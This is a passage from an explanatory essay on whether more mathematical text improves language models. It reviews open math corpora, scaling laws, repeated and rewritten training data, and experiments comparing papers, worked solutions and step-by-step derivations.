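The analogy fails at the start of training. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so AlphaZero has something to learn from its first game. A language model with no training picks tokens more or less at random. Suppose that it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that a correct answer needs five particular tokens in a row. Its chance of success on one attempt is

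(1/50,000)⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴

Even after a hundred million attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 3 in 10¹⁶. If every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to learn from.

By contrast, if a model has already learned enough mathematics from text to solve a problem even 2 per cent of the time, it will very probably succeed at least once in 128 attempts, and training can build on that success. Practice therefore becomes useful once text has taught the model enough to succeed occasionally, even if it is not yet reliable. Finding out how much text that takes requires experiments on reinforcement learning.

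AlphaZero also had an opponent that was always at its own level. Mathematics has no opponent, so someone has to supply problems that are hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to solve occasionally. If the proofs are written in prose, someone also has to decide whether they are correct, which brings back the marking problem.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge much of this. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and they note that knowledge from human data reduced the need for exploration. They also accept that earlier agents like AlphaZero did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Their examples support the claim that practice can take a system well beyond the text it started from, but do not show that the system could have done without that text.

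Silver and Sutton's main empirical premise is that useful human data is running out, which they assert without measuring it. The claim seems too strong, at least for smaller models, because an 8-billion-parameter model did much better when lost equations were restored to web pages that others had already collected. A more direct test would give a strong model a large amount of new human-written mathematics and compare it with a copy given the same amount of other text. A substantial gain would count against their argument.

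The premise about new theorems needs no such test, but it gives the argument little support. A theorem that nobody has written down may still follow from definitions and methods in standard textbooks, and mathematicians who learned from textbooks regularly prove new theorems.

In *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025) report that the experts they spoke to agreed almost unanimously that unreliable reasoning comes mainly from model architecture and learning algorithms. They do not give the number of experts or their reasons, so this is weak evidence. The paper that introduced MATH also called for new algorithms, but fifteen months later Minerva passed the paper's 40 per cent mark with an existing architecture. Rodchenko and colleagues also cite o1's failures on FrontierMath, but newer models have since saturated even its hardest tier. They attribute rapid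 progress in mathematics and coding partly to plentiful step-by-step text, which supports the case for mathematical text.

### What mathematicians do not write down

People learning to do research spend much of their time trying ideas that fail. Computational Complexity's *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, suggests that a model can read little about this process. The internet has plenty of text and video on how to solve competition problems, but research papers usually contain little more than theorems and proofs. The blogger has sometimes spent weeks on a theorem and written up only the last day's work.

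In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said that mathematicians convey much of their intuition in conversations, lectures and advice to students, and that printed papers do not capture it. He said the most valuable data would show someone trying something that does not quite work and knowing how to fix it, but mathematicians publish only their successes. A year later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the missing data also includes conjectures that looked reasonable until people saw that they were wrong and changed them. Mathematicians do not record this trial and error because it is embarrassing, he said, so AI cannot train on it. A model trained on every published paper could therefore learn mathematicians' results without learning how they searched for them.

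In his 2026 interview with Patel, Tao guesses that the astronomer Johannes Kepler had many failed ideas that he never published, but he does not blame missing records for the weaknesses of AI. He complains instead that models try something, fail and start again, whereas two mathematicians working together gradually improve an idea that does not yet work. He would also like a semi-formal language for strategies, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a plan is promising.

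Those who think something is missing from mathematical text disagree about whether anyone could record it. The Computational Complexity post considers giving every mathematician a camera to capture each conversation and abandoned idea, and concludes that even this would probably not be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain where a clever idea came from.

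Others are more hopeful. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) calls for datasets that cover the work of finding a proof, including the small tasks mathematicians often perform along the way. It also recommends the "motivated proof", which George Pólya introduced in 1949. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers defines a motivated proof as a presentation that makes clear where the ideas come from. Much of the literature instead presents definitions and lemmas that seem to come out of nowhere and prove useful only much later. Gowers is working on a database of motivated proofs to help address this.

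Such a database could itself consist of natural-language mathematical text. This version of the argument is only against collecting more of the usual papers, so someone who accepts it may still expect the right kind of text to help a lot.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A few days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the results extraordinarily impressive. He guessed that models do best when they can try a great many ideas, most of them not especially new, until one works. He thought people were still better at surprising arguments that come from digging deeper into a problem. As some support, he noted that experts were often amazed at first but then decided that a suitable specialist could have found the approach with a small hint. He expected his description to go out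 of date quickly.

According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers thinks that models may not automatically learn to recognize promising ideas, because they learn from "tidied up proofs" that hide how their discoverers were thinking, and because a system fast enough to try everything has little need to learn which ideas to drop. He said he would change his mind if a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line, and the solution was a short argument that few experts had expected.

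Papers clearly leave out most failed attempts, but it is much less certain that models need human records of them. Tao said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AlphaZero had developed a kind of sense of smell for good and bad positions, and that AI might begin to compete with mathematicians if it could do the same for proof strategies. AlphaZero acquired this sense from its own games, including the ones it lost. A reader of the Computational Complexity post similarly asked why AI could not explore false leads itself instead of watching people do it. Reinforcement learning already produces huge numbers of failed attempts, although a reward based only on the final answer does not show where an attempt went wrong.

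Polished text also has advantages. *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports on Tao's talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Tao said mathematicians had not emphasised the process behind their results, but he also called centuries of standard definitions, mature theories and textbooks a big reason for AI's success in mathematics. Removing false starts also leaves clear statements and methods that a model can reuse.

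To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same theorems and the same number of tokens, one with polished proofs and the other with proofs that include the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. If both did equally well on unfamiliar problems, records of failed attempts would probably matter less than Tao and Gowers suggest.

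## How much mathematical text is left and what further tokens buy

Even if more mathematical text would help, developers can only train on what exists. Most of what they use comes from the web, and several teams have published large collections of mathematical web text since 2023.

### The open corpora

*MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) presented a web corpus about eighteen times the size of *OpenWebMath* (2023). The newest entries in the table are UltraData-Math, described in *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (2026), and a corpus of rewritten pages, described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

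| Corpus | Date | Unique tokens | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathPile | 2023 | 9.5 billion | Mostly research papers |
| OpenWebMath | October 2023 | 14.7 billion | Common Crawl |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 2023 | 55 billion | OpenWebMath, research papers, mathematical code |
| InfiMM-WebMath | 2024 | 40 billion | Common Crawl |
| FineMath-3+ | 2024 | 34 billion | Common Crawl |
| MegaMath-Web | April 2025 | 263.9 billion | Common Crawl |
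| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | August 2025 | 133.3 billion | Common Crawl pages from four earlier corpora |
| UltraData-Math, filtered | February 2026 | 170 billion | Web pages |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max-OSS | October 2026 | 67.4 billion | Common Crawl pages that a model rewrote |

These figures add up to nearly 790 billion tokens, but the corpora contain far less distinct text. Common Crawl takes repeated snapshots of the web, and the teams worked from nearly the same ones. Zhou and colleagues used 99 snapshots from 2014 to 2024, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used 98 from the same years. A clear page on integration by parts will probably pass every team's filter and end up in every corpus.

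Teams also reuse each other's lists of web addresses. The FineMath team added the addresses in OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath to its own, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took all of theirs from those three corpora and MegaMath. A model may train on several versions of the same page. The mix in *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, includes MegaMath, Nemotron-CC-Math and refined copies of Nemotron-CC-Math.

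*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, says that removing duplicates cut two corpora by about a third, OpenWebMath from 14.7 to 10 billion tokens and InfiMM-WebMath from 40 to 27 billion. Some of the duplicates may have been within a single corpus rather than shared between corpora. Corpora from different sources overlap much less. OpenWebMath shares very little with ProofPile, an earlier collection of papers, textbooks and formal proofs.

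The totals also depend on how strictly a team defines good mathematical text. FineMath was drawn from 6.5 trillion tokens extracted from sites likely to contain mathematics. A quality filter left 34 billion of them, and a stricter one left 10 billion. Judging by the largest corpora, Common Crawl contains about 50 billion tokens of clear explanatory mathematics and perhaps 260 billion of anything mathematical, at least in English.

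### Whether the web has run out

Shao and colleagues stopped collecting data for DeepSeekMath when they already had nearly 98 per cent of what their fourth pass found. Their classifier had almost stopped finding new pages, but this does not show that they had exhausted the mathematical web by early 2024, because a classifier can miss whole kinds of page. On a measure that combines precision and coverage, Zhou and colleagues' classifier scored over 90 per cent on pages like those in its training set. It averaged 81.8 per cent on papers, forum posts, encyclopedia articles and textbooks, until they improved its training and raised the average to 98.8 per cent.

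MegaMath-Web is more than twice the size of DeepSeekMath's web corpus, even though it is in English only. Much of the extra text may be of little use, since training on MegaMath-Web led to the lowest MATH score in its group when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared corpora. They put mathematics at less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl, and found that loosening a classifier to catch more of it let in many more irrelevant pages.

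Developers have since mostly reprocessed the same pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, still lists Nemotron-CC-Math and MegaMath as sources of mathematics. The LLM-jp team, however, went back to Common Crawl and rebuilt an existing corpus of rewritten pages from every snapshot up to 2025. Their version has more documents (83 million, up from 69 million) but fewer tokens (67.4 billion, down from 79.4 billion). They used a different model to select and rewrite the pages, and it wrote shorter documents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast the mathematical web is growing.

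### Books, papers and private collections

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much mathematical text remains outside the open corpora, but figures for text on all subjects give some rough limits.

*K2-V2* counts 11.1 billion words in arXiv papers on mathematics, physics and computer science up to the end of 2023. It puts MegaMath-Web at 137 billion words, which works out to nearly two tokens per word. At that rate, the arXiv papers contain about 20 billion tokens. Open corpora already include many of these papers.

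Books are a bigger gap. The textbook portion of MathPile has only 42 million tokens in about 4,000 documents. They average about 10,000 tokens each, so many must be lecture notes or extracts. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of about a million volumes from Harvard's library, with 242 billion tokens. If one volume in fifty were mathematical, which is a guess, the collection would add about 5 billion tokens of mathematics.

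Common Crawl also misses much of the text in long PDFs because it cuts off files above a size limit. Until March 2025 the limit was about one megabyte. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that this limit truncated 23 per cent of the documents in one PDF corpus, and that those documents held 63 per cent of the text. Common Crawl has since raised the limit fivefold, but documents that exceed it still hold 30 per cent of the text. Textbooks, theses and lecture notes are often long PDFs, so the loss may be large for mathematics.

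Private collections are the hardest to judge. Zhou and colleagues list the unreleased corpus used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math model at 1 trillion tokens, but part of it is synthetic.

Papers, books and PDFs together might add tens of billions of tokens. That could double the supply of good mathematical text, but probably would not multiply it by ten unless private collections are very large.

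### What a doubling buys

To estimate what extra text is worth, researchers use a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
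- A and a describe how much the model's limited size adds to the loss and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data.

If b is 0.28, a value that researchers often use for general text, doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82. If the loss is 2.00 and that term accounts for 0.20 of it, one doubling lowers the loss to 1.965, a second to 1.936 and a third to 1.912. Each doubling requires twice as much new text as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

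Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data. If a similar law held for mathematical text alone, a developer starting with the 133 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math would need about 1.6 trillion to halve that term, which is more than even the closed Qwen corpus contains.

The law does not directly cover that case, because D counts all tokens. Adding 50 billion mathematical tokens to a run of 1 trillion raises D by 5 per cent and lowers the data term by only 1.4 per cent. The loss on mathematical text would probably fall by more, but a law for general text cannot be used to predict by how much.

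The exponent also varies with the text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of web text. Filtering and rewriting the text changed the exponents as well as the other constants. Doubling the data removes 13 per cent of the data term if the exponent b is 0.2, but 24 per cent if b is 0.4. They also found that the best version for small models could be a poor choice for large ones, so the many corpus comparisons that use small models may not hold for larger ones.

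### From loss to test scores

Loss can fall smoothly without test scores rising smoothly. Many tokens in a solution are ordinary wording, and a model can get better at predicting those without getting better at the steps that determine the answer. Errors also accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ.

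| Chance of getting each step right | Two-step problems solved | Ten-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 95 to 99 per cent adds 8 points on the short problems and 30 on the long ones. The same improvement can therefore look like levelling off on an easy test and a sharp gain on a harder one.

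Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted scaling laws directly to test scores. They tested Pythia, a family of older models, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. When the models had one attempt at each GSM8K problem, the fitted curve approached a ceiling of about 14 per cent however much computation went into pretraining. With 100 or more attempts, the ceiling disappeared. A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, gave a one-attempt ceiling of about 2 per cent. Newer models of similar size score far higher than either ceiling, so the ceilings probably reflect weak models and the choice of formula more than a real limit.

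Their forecasts were reliable only for target models that used up to about 100 times the computation of the largest model in the fit. A third formula used the probability a model assigns to correct reference solutions. Its constants were much more stable, and settled even when the models in the fit used about 100,000 times less computation than the target. How well a model predicts worked solutions may therefore be a steadier guide to its test scores than the amount of training.

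### One model over four trillion tokens

*ZGCM-1* (September 2026) reports test scores for 54 saved versions of an open 7-billion-parameter base model, taken after 0.04 to 4.19 trillion tokens of training and tested without fine-tuning. The table shows averages over five neighbouring versions. GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

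| Test | Start | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% |
| MATH | 6.8% | 20.4% | 32.8% | 38.4% |
| MMLU | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% |

Progress on GSM8K almost stopped after 2.5 trillion tokens. This is partly because the last interval covers only about two-thirds of a doubling in tokens, but the gain per doubling also fell, from about 15 points to 3. The other two mathematics tests showed little or no slowdown. The gain per doubling rose from about 19 to 23 points on GSM-Symbolic and fell from 10 to 9 on MATH.

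The developers measured these differences on only 50 problems each for GSM-Symbolic and MATH, and no more than 200 for GSM8K. After 2.5 trillion tokens, the model solved about seven more problems on GSM-Symbolic, three more on MATH and at most four more on GSM8K. It also finished with a higher score on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, although changing names and numbers should not make problems easier. The 50 GSM-Symbolic problems may have been an easy sample. The developers say that only the overall trend on the 50-problem tests is informative.

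The run also does not isolate the effect of mathematical text, so its curves show the effect of training on more of the whole mixture. Web text was the largest source throughout, alongside some mathematics, code and research papers, and the share of mathematics and code rose after the first 0.99 trillion tokens.

The next stage of training improved the model much more. The developers mid-trained it on another 600 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics and another fifth code. After brief fine-tuning, it solved 74.1 per cent of a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.8 per cent for the version before this stage. The gain cannot all be attributed to mathematics, because the new mix included worked reasoning and instructions, and the later version also had an extra pass of fine-tuning. Still, the model clearly had more to learn from text after its progress on GSM8K slowed.

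### Reading the same text again

Developers who run short of new text can repeat what they have. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists four passes through 73 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math, for a total of 292 billion.

A model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, so a scaling law has to discount repeated tokens. Ardalani and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Muennighoff and others to replace D, the number of training tokens, with an effective number of tokens. If a model trains four times on a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, it processes 400 billion tokens, but the effective number is between 100 and 400 billion because the model learns less from each further pass. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that scores soon levelled off when they repeated smaller corpora many times.

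Too much repetition can also harm a model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried to train the best possible 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. They tuned the number of passes along with other settings and reached a loss of 3.55. Further passes made the model worse.

### Rewriting it

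Rewriting gives a model new wording for old content, and developers already rely on it heavily. In *K2-Horizon*, about three-quarters of the tokens from the main public web collections are synthetic, mostly rephrasings, translations and question-and-answer pairs.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on mathematics in *MIND*. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to turn short passages from 4 billion tokens of OpenWebMath into conversations, for example between a teacher and a student. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 33 billion mathematical tokens and 17 billion tokens of web text, changing only the source of the mathematical tokens between runs.

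The model scored 13.0 per cent on GSM8K and 4.9 per cent on MATH with the raw pages. Conversations raised the GSM8K score by 4.8 to 12.8 points, depending on their style, but the MATH score by only 0.5 to 1.3. They helped most when one speaker knew more than the other and had to explain. Plain rephrasing by the same Llama model lowered the GSM8K score to 11.7 per cent and raised the MATH score to 5.5 per cent.

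Akter and colleagues used all seven styles of conversation to turn the 4 billion tokens into 43 billion. A model trained on these scored an average of 2.9 points higher across GSM8K and MATH than one trained on all of OpenWebMath. They list GSM8K, but not MATH, among the tests on which the conversations did better.

Part of the gain over the raw 4 billion tokens may come from less repetition, because training went through the raw tokens about eight times but did not finish one pass through the 43 billion tokens of conversation. New wording alone cannot explain the gain, though, because plain rephrasing did not help on GSM8K.

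Kim and colleagues measured how much real text rewriting can replace. They had Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, produce up to 32 new texts for each web page, and compared three ways of using them:

1. Simple rephrasing treats each new version as a separate document.
2. Stitching joins all the versions of a page, and the page itself, into one very long document, or megadoc.
3. The third method splits the page into pieces and inserts a passage of reasoning before each new piece, explaining how it follows from what came before.

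With 32 new texts per page, simple rephrasing lowered the loss on real web text from 3.55 to 3.41. Reaching this loss without rewriting would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much real text. The estimate was 1.64 for stitched megadocs and 1.80 for megadocs with inserted reasoning. The gains from simple rephrasing seemed to level off at about 32 versions per page, while the gains from megadocs showed less sign of leveling off.

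However, it takes many synthetic tokens to replace one real token. At their average length, the 32 rephrasings of every page total about 3.7 billion tokens, and they replaced only about 96 million tokens of real text, or roughly 39 synthetic tokens for each real one. Inserted reasoning needed about 14 for each real one. Generating synthetic text may still be worthwhile for a developer with spare computing power and no new text.

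It is uncertain whether these figures apply to mathematics. The experiments used a tiny model and general web text, and Kim and colleagues note that an earlier study of inserted reasoning found no improvement in loss on mathematical web text.

### New information or easier learning

A program that rewrites a page using only that page cannot add information about the world. In the notation of information theory, if W is what there is to learn, R the original text and S the rewritten version, then

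I(W; S) ≤ I(W; R)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. But a language model can also draw on other text that it has read, and add facts and methods that were not on the page.

Rewriting can make mathematics easier to learn even when it adds no new facts. For example, a page might state without proof that the square of an even number is divisible by 4. A rewritten version might add that an even number has the form 2k, so its square is 4k². A reader could in principle derive that step from the original page, but a small model that only predicts the next token may never do so unless the step is written out.

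The evidence is consistent with both accounts. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, training on explanatory conversations helped much more than training on paraphrases written by the same model, so the added explanations seem to matter. But the model that wrote the conversations had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the model trained on them, and it may have drawn on knowledge that the original pages lacked.

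Kim and colleagues' rephrasings were usually less detailed than the originals, yet they improved predictions of real web text. Stitching a page together with its paraphrases also worked slightly better when the original came last. They suspect that reconstructing a detailed text from a looser one is more useful than the reverse. Both findings suggest that the synthetic text makes learning easier. But the rewriter was far more capable than the model it helped to train, so it may also have added knowledge of its own, a concern they raise especially about the inserted reasoning. They argue that this extra knowledge does not fully explain the gains, partly because more capable models gained more from the synthetic text.

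A decisive test would be to train the rewriter only on the same real text as the model that learns from its output. Kim and colleagues say this would cost too much at the scale where a rewriter becomes competent. If the gain from rewriting remained, developers could get more out of a fixed stock of mathematical text. If it disappeared, rewriting would mainly transfer knowledge from a stronger model, and the strongest models would benefit least.

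## Which kinds of mathematical text help

Scaling laws typically measure data by the number of tokens, but a research paper, a forum answer and a worked exam solution may teach a model different things. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a range of mathematical datasets in *More Data or Better Data?* and concluded that a clearer format, or examples written by a stronger model, often helps more than extra volume. If the kind of text matters more than the amount, a little well-chosen text should help more than a lot of ordinary text, and some kinds of mathematical text should have almost no effect.

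### Research papers

In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that training on research papers brought no notable improvement on any of their tests, even though experts write these papers and they contain the newest results. One collection they used, MathPile, has 8.9 billion tokens by their count, over 85 per cent of them from arXiv papers. The other has 28 billion tokens and consists of the source files of every arXiv paper, without comments, bibliographies or macros. They trained a general model with 1.3 billion parameters on each collection for 150 billion tokens. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on code, on each collection for 40 billion tokens.

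| Model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, science and mathematics | Proofs in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | none | 2.9% | 3.0% | 19.5% | not tested |
| 1.3 billion | MathPile | 2.7% | 3.3% | 15.7% | not tested |
| 1.3 billion | all arXiv papers | 3.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% | not tested |
| 7 billion | none | 29.0% | 12.5% | 38.1% | 21.7% |
| 7 billion | MathPile | 23.6% | 11.5% | 35.8% | 16.4% |
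| 7 billion | all arXiv papers | 28.1% | 11.1% | 35.2% | 11.9% |

The larger model got worse on every test in the table. Repeating the training data is probably not the main reason. The small model made about 17 training passes over MathPile, but another copy of it made 11 passes over OpenWebMath and still reached 8.9 per cent on MATH.

Training on papers alone may have caused some of the drop in scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and a score of 9.0 suggests that the small model often failed to give a usable answer. On a Chinese school test, its score fell from 12.3 per cent to 1.2 per cent after training on MathPile. These results partly show that the model became less likely to give usable answers.

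Shao and colleagues are cautious about their conclusion because they had not tested papers in combination with other text, on larger models, or on tasks such as turning formal theorems into prose. They also kept papers in the training data for their final 7-billion-parameter model, at 10 per cent of the mix, or 50 billion tokens. Papers made up two-sevenths of the mix in their Proof-Pile-2 run, which did better than training on OpenWebMath alone, though the mathematical code in Proof-Pile-2 may explain the difference.

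These tests could hardly have shown a benefit for research mathematics. Most of the questions came from school or university exams, and the olympiad-level problems in Isabelle included a prose proof for the model to translate. A paper can give a researcher a lemma or technique that few textbooks contain, but no GSM8K problem needs one, and a model that solves 3 per cent of MATH could not have used one. The finding is good evidence that papers are a poor way to teach small models school mathematics. Testing whether papers help with research would require comparing strong models trained on papers with strong models trained on other mathematical text, on research problems.

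The way experts write may partly explain the result. *daVinci-LLM*, a report on an open 3-billion-parameter model, points out that technical papers compress their reasoning and assume a lot of background, which makes them hard for a model to learn from.

### Problems with worked solutions

Worked solutions are closer to the answers needed on the tests. In *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared them with general mathematical web text. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which predates OpenWebMath and so cannot already have been trained on it. Each run lasted up to 25,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, 60 per cent of them mathematical. Only the source of the mathematical text differed between runs. The two entrance exams in the table are Chinese exams translated into English.

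| Mathematical text | GSM8K | MATH | College entrance | High-school entrance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.4% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Web text only | 28.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 30.7% | 19.1% |
| 70% web text, 30% problems | 42.2% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 63.3% | 36.9% |
| 50% web text, 50% problems | 44.9% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| 30% web text, 70% problems | 48.3% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
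| Problems only | 40.1% | 25.1% | 29.8% | 68.2% | 40.8% |

The problems-only run had 7.2 billion unique mathematical tokens, about half as many as the web-only run, and a full run would repeat them almost nine times. Its model still scored more than twice as high on average as the web-only model. This is strong evidence that the kind of text can matter more than the amount, at least on these tests.

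But all four tests, and much of the training data, consist of short-answer problems. Chen and colleagues removed any training text that shared more than 100 bytes (about 100 English characters) with a test, which catches copies but not similar problems. Another of their experiments suggests that models mostly learned to solve the kinds of problems they trained on. Adding 0.83 billion tokens of middle-school problems to the web-only mix raised the high-school entrance score by 24.0 points, but it raised GSM8K by only 1.2 and left the college entrance score unchanged. Adding high-school problems to the web-only mix raised the college entrance score by 14.9 points and the high-school entrance score by 3.5, but lowered GSM8K by 4.2. Web text may have taught the models other things that these tests do not measure.

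Harder problems helped more. The team supplemented the web-only mix with either easy problems, whose solutions took one to three steps, or hard problems, whose solutions took at least eight. The average score reached 30.8 per cent with the easy problems and 41.5 per cent with the hard ones. The hard set had fewer problems but about 1.8 times as many tokens, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. Even the model trained on hard problems improved most on easy ones, by 20.9 points, compared with 4.5 points on hard ones.

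Chen and colleagues also trained models on solutions that contain mistakes, which is relevant to Tao's complaint that mathematicians publish only their successes. In one version, they inserted a later step of a solution too early, followed by a marker for going back. The average score fell slightly, from 39.5 to 39.1 per cent. In another version, a weaker model attempted each problem, and a stronger model pointed out the mistakes and continued correctly from there. The average rose to 50.6 per cent, and the MATH score from 20.1 to 35.9 per cent. Perhaps models learn more from real mistakes than from invented ones. However, the corrected attempts contained nearly three times as many tokens as the invented mistakes, and the trained models may have picked up some of the stronger model's ability.

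*daVinci-LLM* reports a similar advantage for question-and-answer text much later in training. After 6 trillion tokens, raising the share of code, mathematics and science brought only marginal gains, while making question-and-answer text 30 per cent of the mix brought substantially larger ones, especially in code and science.

### Text that shows its steps

Worked solutions also include more of the reasoning than most web pages do. In another *daVinci-LLM* experiment, Qwen3, a 235-billion-parameter model, tidied mathematical web pages. It cut digressions, picked out the main formulas and arranged scattered steps into orderly proofs, with instructions not to change the meaning. Training on the tidied pages gave a MATH score of 45.0 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for the same amount of training on the originals. The GSM8K score rose only from 64.1 to 65.4 per cent. The larger gain on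 MATH makes sense, because clearer steps should matter most in long solutions.

*More Data or Better Data?* also reports a smaller experiment with books on intermediate algebra. Training on about 130 million tokens from the books brought little improvement. Training on a version that a 72-billion-parameter model had rewritten as teaching material, with added explanations, raised the MATH score by 1.72 points. But this version was almost six times as long, so the gain could be due to the extra text as much as to its quality.

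In both experiments, a strong model wrote the better text and may have added its own knowledge. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, largely avoided this problem by searching mathematical text they already had for step-by-step derivations. They first measured what mathematics as a whole contributes.

### Taking mathematics out

Their paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven parts: web text, code, code mixed with explanation, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and text in many languages. The team trained models from scratch on the full mixture, on a mixture without code, and on a mixture without mathematics. When they removed a part, they drew more from the others to keep the total amount of training data the same.

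Training probably covered only a small part of the corpus. The paper does not state how many tokens each run used, but it lists 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length, that would be about 200 billion tokens.

The main results come from a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many small networks. Including mathematics raised the model's score by 37.11 per cent on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming. It lowered the model's scores by 17.30 per cent on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do, and by 6.12 per cent on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks.

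These figures are almost certainly relative percentages, although Zhao and colleagues do not label them that way. In their detailed results for four other models, no CodeForces score is higher than 5.9 per cent, which is too low for changes of 37 points. These four models, two of them without experts, also allow a check on the headline results. The table gives each score without mathematics in the training data, then with it.

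| Model | GSM8K | MATH | CodeForces | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 25.3% → 54.6% | 7.0% → 26.4% | 3.9% → 5.6% | 21.1% → 24.8% |
| 16 experts | 22.3% → 46.4% | 8.8% → 24.0% | 1.2% → 1.2% | 14.3% → 19.1% |
| No experts, 5 billion parameters | 44.3% → 64.6% | 11.6% → 38.0% | 5.9% → 1.2% | 34.9% → 35.9% |
| No experts, 1 billion parameters | 11.0% → 27.0% | 3.0% → 22.8% | 1.2% → 1.2% | 11.9% → 13.4% |

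The two mathematics columns show how much a model depends on mathematical text. Without it, every model lost more than 60 per cent of its MATH score, even though it trained on more of everything else. Some mathematics must have remained in the web pages, books and explained code, so a model that had seen none would probably do even worse.

The effects on programming are much less certain. Zhao and colleagues say that these models show the same general pattern, but mathematics improved the CruxEval scores of all four and the CodeForces score of only one. The detailed results also contain at least one error, because the 16-expert and 32-expert models have identical overall programming scores even though their scores on the individual tests differ. It would be unwise to conclude that mathematics harms a model's ability to reason about code.

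The MBPP loss is compatible with the finding of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues that Nemotron-CC-Math improved scores on MBPP+, a stricter version of the same test. They compared it only with other mathematical corpora, so it did not replace any code, and it preserved the code on web pages. Zhao and colleagues compared a mixture that included mathematics with one that had more code instead. Nemotron-CC-Math can therefore be better for programming than other mathematical corpora, even if extra code would be better still. The loss may also be noise, since with mathematics the MBPP score fell from 34.8 to 33.0 per cent for the 32-expert model but rose from 18.0 to 19.2 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model.

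Including code also left less room for mathematics. Adding standalone programs lowered the headline model's average mathematics score by 14.38 per cent. The other four models also scored lower on MATH with code. On OlympiadBench, the headline model's score fell by 47.16 per cent with code, while the other four models scored higher.

### Choosing derivations by their layout

Zhao and colleagues then kept the amount of mathematics fixed and changed what it consisted of. They expected that text with clear intermediate steps would help most, and they found it in an unusual way:

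1. They trained a small classifier to tell 200,000 samples of program code from 200,000 passages of ordinary web text. The code samples contained no mathematics.
2. They ran the classifier over their mathematical text and selected the passages that looked most like code.
3. They replaced some of the ordinary mathematical text with these passages.

The method works because a careful derivation is laid out somewhat like a program, with short lines, many symbols and a clear order. One example in the paper is to find every integer n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. In the solution, d stands for the divisor. Dividing n³ by d leaves a remainder of 1, so n⁵ + n² + 1 reduces to 2n² + 1, and subtracting 2d leaves −2n − 1. So d must divide 2n + 1, which is possible only if n is −2, −1, 0 or 1. Each stage of the solution has a numbered heading.

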